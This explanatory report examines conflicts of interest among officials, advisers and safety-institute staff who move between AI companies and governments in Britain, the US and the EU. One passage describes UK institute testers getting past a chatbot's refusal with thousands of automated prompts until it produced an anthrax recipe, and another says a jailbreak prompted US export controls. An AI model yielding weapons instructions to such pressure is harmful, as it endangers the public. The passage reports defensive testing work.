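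On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would lead its work with governments outside North America. He planned to keep the ARIA post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), her letter to the AI minister. ARIA invests public money in research, much of it related to AI, and it already had a commercial licence with Anthropic.

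Officials had learned of his plans on 31 July and decided that the conflict was manageable. According to the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), they applied the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would step aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and would not use ARIA's information to help the company. *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Anthropic said ARIA's executives handled purchasing and spending decisions. Anthropic later added that Clifford had played no part in their commercial discussions and could not see them.

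Clifford resigned within days, saying he did not want the new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). At the government's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November while it looked for a successor. Stricter safeguards applied for those two months. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the ministry every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

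openDemocracy objected that he would still have access to commercially sensitive information, at a time when Anthropic was buying start-ups. Stepping aside from a decision does not remove what someone has already learned. McDonald's safeguards therefore also restricted what Clifford could do with information, although a breach of that rule would be much harder to notice than his presence at a meeting.

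The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026) reported that nobody had accused him of acting improperly. No one has shown that he shaped the action plan for Anthropic's benefit, either. The safeguards for his last two months also required him to keep commercially or politically sensitive government information confidential. This requirement could cover what he learned about the government's AI plans while advising two prime ministers, which may be more valuable to Anthropic than anything he knew about ARIA.

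### How US officials can keep their investments

In the United States, officials commit a crime if they take part in a matter that will directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child or an outside organisation they work for. The law covers contracts, individual cases and rules aimed at an identifiable industry, but not broad policies that affect a large and varied group of people. It would probably cover an export rule for AI chips, but might not cover a national plan for energy, schools and research.

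The official can sell the investment, step aside from the matter, or get an ethics waiver, which is written permission to work on it anyway. The person who appointed the official can grant a waiver if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work, so the decision rests with an administration that has already chosen the official. Members of advisory committees can also get a waiver if the government's need for their services outweighs the conflict.

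Many outside experts serve as special government employees, who work for the government at most 130 days a year and may keep their private jobs. The law on financial conflicts still applies to them, but they usually disclose their finances confidentially. Unlike regular officials, they cannot defer tax on the profits when they sell assets to remove a conflict, so selling may cost them more. The Revolving Door Project argues that Trump has used this status to bring technology investors into government.

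### David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan

David Sacks, the most powerful of these investors, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He served as a special government employee and remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. The White House gave him two ethics waivers that year, first for cryptocurrency and then for AI. According to the waivers, he had sold or was selling most of his holdings in both fields. The cryptocurrency waiver recorded that he and Craft had sold more than $200 million of digital assets, at least $85 million of which was his own.

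In November 2025 The New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments. It counted at least 449 in companies with ties to AI, which his policies could help directly or indirectly. His filings classed hundreds of the companies as software or hardware businesses, though they advertised themselves as AI companies. The waivers did not give the value of his remaining investments or the dates of his sales, so outsiders could not work out whether he had profited.

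Sacks rejected the findings. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules, that the Office of Government Ethics had decided which types of AI investment he needed to sell, and that government service had cost him money.

The number of investments is a poor guide to the size of a conflict of interest. Most software start-ups now use AI, and a small stake in one of them might barely change in value when the government relaxes a rule. A single large stake in a model developer could matter far more than hundreds of such stakes. To judge the conflict, the public would need to know the value of each holding, which the waivers left out.

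Sacks wrote most of Trump's December 2025 order limiting state regulation of AI, according to a Politico report cited in ExecutiveGov's *Top US Federal AI Officials*. OpenAI and other companies had wanted federal rules to override state ones. An official with investments in AI therefore drafted a measure that the industry wanted, which is a closer link between an interest and a decision than exists for any of the officials who left for AI companies. The Revolving Door Project, in its profile of Sacks, accuses him of steering policy for the industry's benefit.

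But Sacks might have written the same order without the investments. He and the administration had long favoured light regulation. Congress had already considered and dropped a ten-year suspension of state AI laws in 2025. After Sacks left the White House post in early 2026 to join the president's council of science advisers, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued the campaign against state laws.

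Policy towards the most advanced models became stricter after Sacks left. Axios described the June export controls on Anthropic as effectively a licensing system. In October Trump gave the AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose new task force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Sacks may have been holding back tougher measures, but officials had also become alarmed about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial system, which would have put pressure on any adviser.

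Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments. He planned to leave the White House post by the end of June 2026. Asia Times lists two other people from the firm who took government posts, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen sits on the same science council as Sacks. These appointments gave the firm's alumni a strong presence in the administration, but they do not show that Krishnan made a decision for the firm's benefit. A former partner may also share the firm's views on regulation without having a stake in its funds.

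### The European Union's AI envoy

Jim Hagemann Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, the German industrial company, and in 2026 the European Commission made him its first AI envoy. Siemens sells AI products and has a direct interest in the EU's AI rules. In 2025 its chief executive, Roland Busch, called for the EU to revise its AI legislation.

In June four campaign groups asked the Commission to revoke the appointment. Their complaint also cites his seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment for data centres, and Temasek, a Singaporean investment company with holdings across the digital industry (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission*). He had suspended his membership of advisory boards at Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai, but the groups said those ties could still influence him. Corporate Europe Observatory,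 one of the four, says he also owns millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry on 10 September and asked the Commission to answer the groups. The Commission had not yet done so, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). In their statements, the groups object to the appointment itself and do not point to any decision in which Snabe favoured one of his companies. Most AI policy would affect at least one of his interests, which include industrial software, energy and investment. The Ombudsman can criticise the Commission and recommend a remedy, but cannot cancel the appointment.

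## AI lab researchers and donor-funded fellows in government

Governments also bring people in from AI companies, above all to staff AI safety institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tries to get models to do things their developers trained them to refuse. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. The institute reports the weaknesses it finds to developers so they can fix them.

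The AI Security Institute cannot fine a company or block a release. It tests models before release because the developers have agreed to let it. It also does research with companies it tests, and its partners include Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere.

A testing body cannot waive a fine or approve a dangerous product, as a captured regulator might, but its staff could run easy tests, describe bad results mildly or keep them private to avoid losing access. They could also concentrate on the dangers that companies like to talk about. Outsiders would find this hard to notice at the British institute, because it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Still, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which suggests it is not trying to please developers.

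The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has since added "Super Intelligence" to its name, changing its initials to CAISSI. It also tests unreleased models in cooperation with the companies, according to Quartz (2026).

Its parent department has much stronger powers, which it used in June 2026 to impose export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, writes that a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, triggered the controls, and that the government heard about it from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. A test result can therefore seriously harm a company even when the testers have no powers of their own.

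Both institutes recruit from the companies because few other people know how to test these models. In June 2023 the British department responsible for AI employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced systems. A year later the British institute had more than 30 technical researchers (AI Safety Institute (2024)), and it now has over 100 technical staff. Salaries below the senior ranks reach at most £145,000 a year, and many staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join.

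Some of them call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they may go back to industry. Like the SEC's trial lawyers, they may then want both to please and to impress future employers.

### Ian Hogarth's investments

Rishi Sunak's government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and early backer of Anthropic, to chair the taskforce that became the British institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four of his investments that fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. He sold his shares in all but Stability AI, from which he arranged to receive no personal gain. He also sold his stake in Faculty, another AI company, although officials had decided it was outside the taskforce's scope.

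The sales took place after he became chair in June 2023, but at prices calculated as of that month. He therefore could not profit from anything that happened to the companies while he was in the post. That mattered most for Anthropic, which was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, The New York Times reported in May 2026. The department did not publish the size of his stakes.

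Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital fund he had founded. He agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell companies within the institute's scope and to give up any direct economic interest in them. The agreement exempts pooled funds in which he is only a passive minority investor, so he could still gain indirectly if such a fund did well.

He also had to recuse himself from purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not share what he learned as chair with his outside businesses. The recusal did not cover decisions about which models to test or what to publish about them, where the main protection was that he had sold the shares.

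Less was public about the arrangements for the taskforce's other members. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said all appointments would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy and the standard rules on outside jobs for people who left. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) reports that The Citizens, a journalism nonprofit, asked the department what this meant in practice and got no answer.

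The Citizens had concerns about the taskforce's advisory board. Matt Clifford, its vice-chair, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, another member, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. The department did not say whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

### From the labs to the British institute and back

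Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she joined the taskforce in October 2023. She became the institute's chief technology officer and advised the prime minister on AI. Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google Brain, joined from Google DeepMind as research director and later became chief scientist (UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024)). The directors have instead come from government. Ollie Ilott, who first ran the taskforce, came from Downing Street, and Adam Beaumont came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Henry de Zoete, a longtime government adviser and former start-up founder, took over in August 2026 (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)).

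In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that when he left DeepMind he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside the companies. He now calls that "a bad take" and blames it partly on "AI lab blinders". He thinks the companies' safety teams use a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink. This is a first-hand account of cultural capture, and it suggests that a person's outlook can change after they leave.

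He also recalls that within days of his arrival, officials asked him to help word the Seoul Commitments, a set of voluntary safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. He was therefore helping to draft promises that Google, his recent employer, would sign. Irving says his task was to get the technical details right. Checking whether he made the text easier for companies to accept would require comparing it with the earlier drafts.

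In 2026 Irving announced that he was leaving to start a nonprofit research organisation, while staying on as an adviser to the institute. Clifford and Sunak went to Anthropic. The official letter on Sunak's application noted that he had last had access to government information 14 months earlier, and that his role would not include advice on specific British policies (UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*). Neither Clifford nor Sunak worked as a tester. Comparing the jobs that testers take next with their reports on those employers would better show whether the institute goes easy on anyone.

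### Paul Christiano's appointment

The US institute started inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency known for careful measurement. In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, named Christiano its head of AI safety (U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). He had run the OpenAI team that worked on making language models behave as intended, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded a research nonprofit that tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

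Christiano was also close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and whose donors fund much of the work on AI risk. The movement's largest funder of that work was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Byline Times reports that when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Christiano worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky.

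A month before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the plan. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, which gives priority to the far future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. The report relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation", one of whom alleged that officials had rushed the hiring. VentureBeat did not say that the sources worked at NIST, so it is hard to tell how many people objected.

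Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for work President Biden's 2023 executive order had given the institute, such as assessing whether AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Kaushik also sympathised with the worried scientists, because testing for hypothetical risks was new to an agency used to well-grounded measurement. Raimondo called Christiano and the other appointees "the best in their fields" in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*.

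Christiano cannot have set the priority that worried his critics, because the executive order listed those dangers before he arrived. He could still have influenced how much attention the institute gave them compared with bias or fraud.

### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were worried about his time at Anthropic. The company was in a bitter dispute with the administration because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions.

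*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder account from the department. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to "move in a different direction" while he was still in the hiring process. It chose Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

There was a reasonable concern about Burns, because the centre was assessing Anthropic's Mythos model that month and he could hardly run the centre while recusing himself from its most urgent case. But he had left Anthropic, and the same White House had given David Sacks a waiver to work on AI policy while he still held technology investments. The officials reportedly objected to Anthropic, which had defied them, and it is unclear whether they would have treated a recruit from a friendlier company the same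 way.

The centre lost a director with direct experience of building these models. The replacement, Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (MeriTalk). By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Officials there had also been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). An official told The Information that the administration planned to move three of the agency's most senior officials to the White House (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). Keeping out people with ties to a company does not make a testing body independent if politicians can direct its staff.

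### Fellows paid from outside

Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and places them in temporary fellowships in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen of these fellows. Their workplaces included the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and congressional committees with a large part in AI legislation.

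Critics cited by Politico feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to distant catastrophes. They also noted the funder's ties to leading AI companies. Besides the OpenAI grant, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Horizon denied promoting a policy agenda. It said that it did not choose fellows for their beliefs about AI risk, and that they worked for their host offices. Open Philanthropy said that Horizon made its own decisions about fellows. But a donor may not need to give orders to influence policy. A programme funded by people worried about catastrophe is likely to attract applicants who share the worry, and an office with no other technical adviser may rely heavily on the one it gets free. The office can still choose which fellows to accept, and can also ignore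 their advice.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also lets federal agencies borrow experts from universities and think tanks, which usually keep paying them. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained to several agencies that "influential AI fellows" hired this way were serving their organisations' funders instead of the public. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) examines one such case.

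Jason Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding. Matheny joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help write AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, but the government reimbursed the university every month for his White House work.

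Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The same year, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer profits personally from the stake, but the charity has more to spend when Anthropic grows.

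### The charge of safety-side capture

Critics argue from these facts that people who warn about AI are capturing its regulation. Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" with a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. On this view, predictions of catastrophe lead governments to demand tests or licences that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot, which protects the leading companies' position. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs the protection of a market with few competitors unless its revenue keeps soaring.

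Byline Times, from the opposite political side, also argues that big companies want to keep out rivals. It adds that talk of future disasters draws attention away from the harm those companies do now.

It is well documented that Open Philanthropy funded CSET and Horizon, and that its main donor owned part of Anthropic. People from these organisations also clearly got close to decisions. The theory further requires that they brought about a rule favouring the leading companies, and the evidence for that is weaker.

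The restriction on selling advanced computer chips to China is the best candidate for a policy compromised by such ties. Semafor called Buchanan one of its "key architects", and Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep such controls. American model developers gain if Chinese rivals have fewer chips. But Anthropic was a new company when Buchanan entered the White House, and its 2025 letter could not have caused a policy that already existed. Many officials with no tie to Open Philanthropy also wanted to slow China's military use of AI. The controls also took business from companies that sell chips. The Trump administration later rescinded the Biden rule on chip exports, so any advantage it gave was not secure.

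Domestic rules fit the theory less well. In 2023 Biden ordered developers of powerful models to test them and share the results with the government, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The licensing system that some senators proposed in 2023 did not become law. The British institute still relies on the companies' consent.

In 2026 the Trump administration, whose officials had mocked such fears, began to plan government reviews of new models before release. Platformer attributes the change to what Mythos could do, not to anyone a donor had placed in government. The toughest measure that followed, the June export controls, took Anthropic's newest models off the market for more than two weeks, which is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic had spent years frightening officials into protecting it.

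That does not rule out an attempt to influence the rules, because a company can seek a rule and get a worse one than it wanted. But it means critics need more evidence than personal and funding ties.

Many people in this network have also backed rules that leading companies opposed. The clearest case is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic dangers and adopt safety plans. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received Open Philanthropy funding and partnered with the British taskforce, co-sponsored the bill through its political arm. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist on the taskforce's advisory board, supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The bill's main duties would have applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, sparing the small companies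 that, in Sacks's theory, such rules are meant to crush.

Anthropic is the exception, because after winning changes to the bill it said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The theory is therefore more plausible for Anthropic than for the industry as a whole, though a company may also support a rule because its leaders believe in it.

Some people have warned about AI at a financial cost to themselves. Hogarth gave up a fortune in Anthropic shares. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in 2026 over the dangers of AI, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested. These cases are evidence against the claim that fear of AI is a sales pitch. They do not resolve the concern at NIST, because sincere people can also lead a public body to focus too much on one kind of risk.

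The current research programme of Britain's AI Security Institute covers cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and the manipulation of people's opinions, but does not list discrimination. Former lab staff may have encouraged that choice of topics, but ministers made part of it themselves when they renamed the institute in 2025 and announced that it would not focus on bias.
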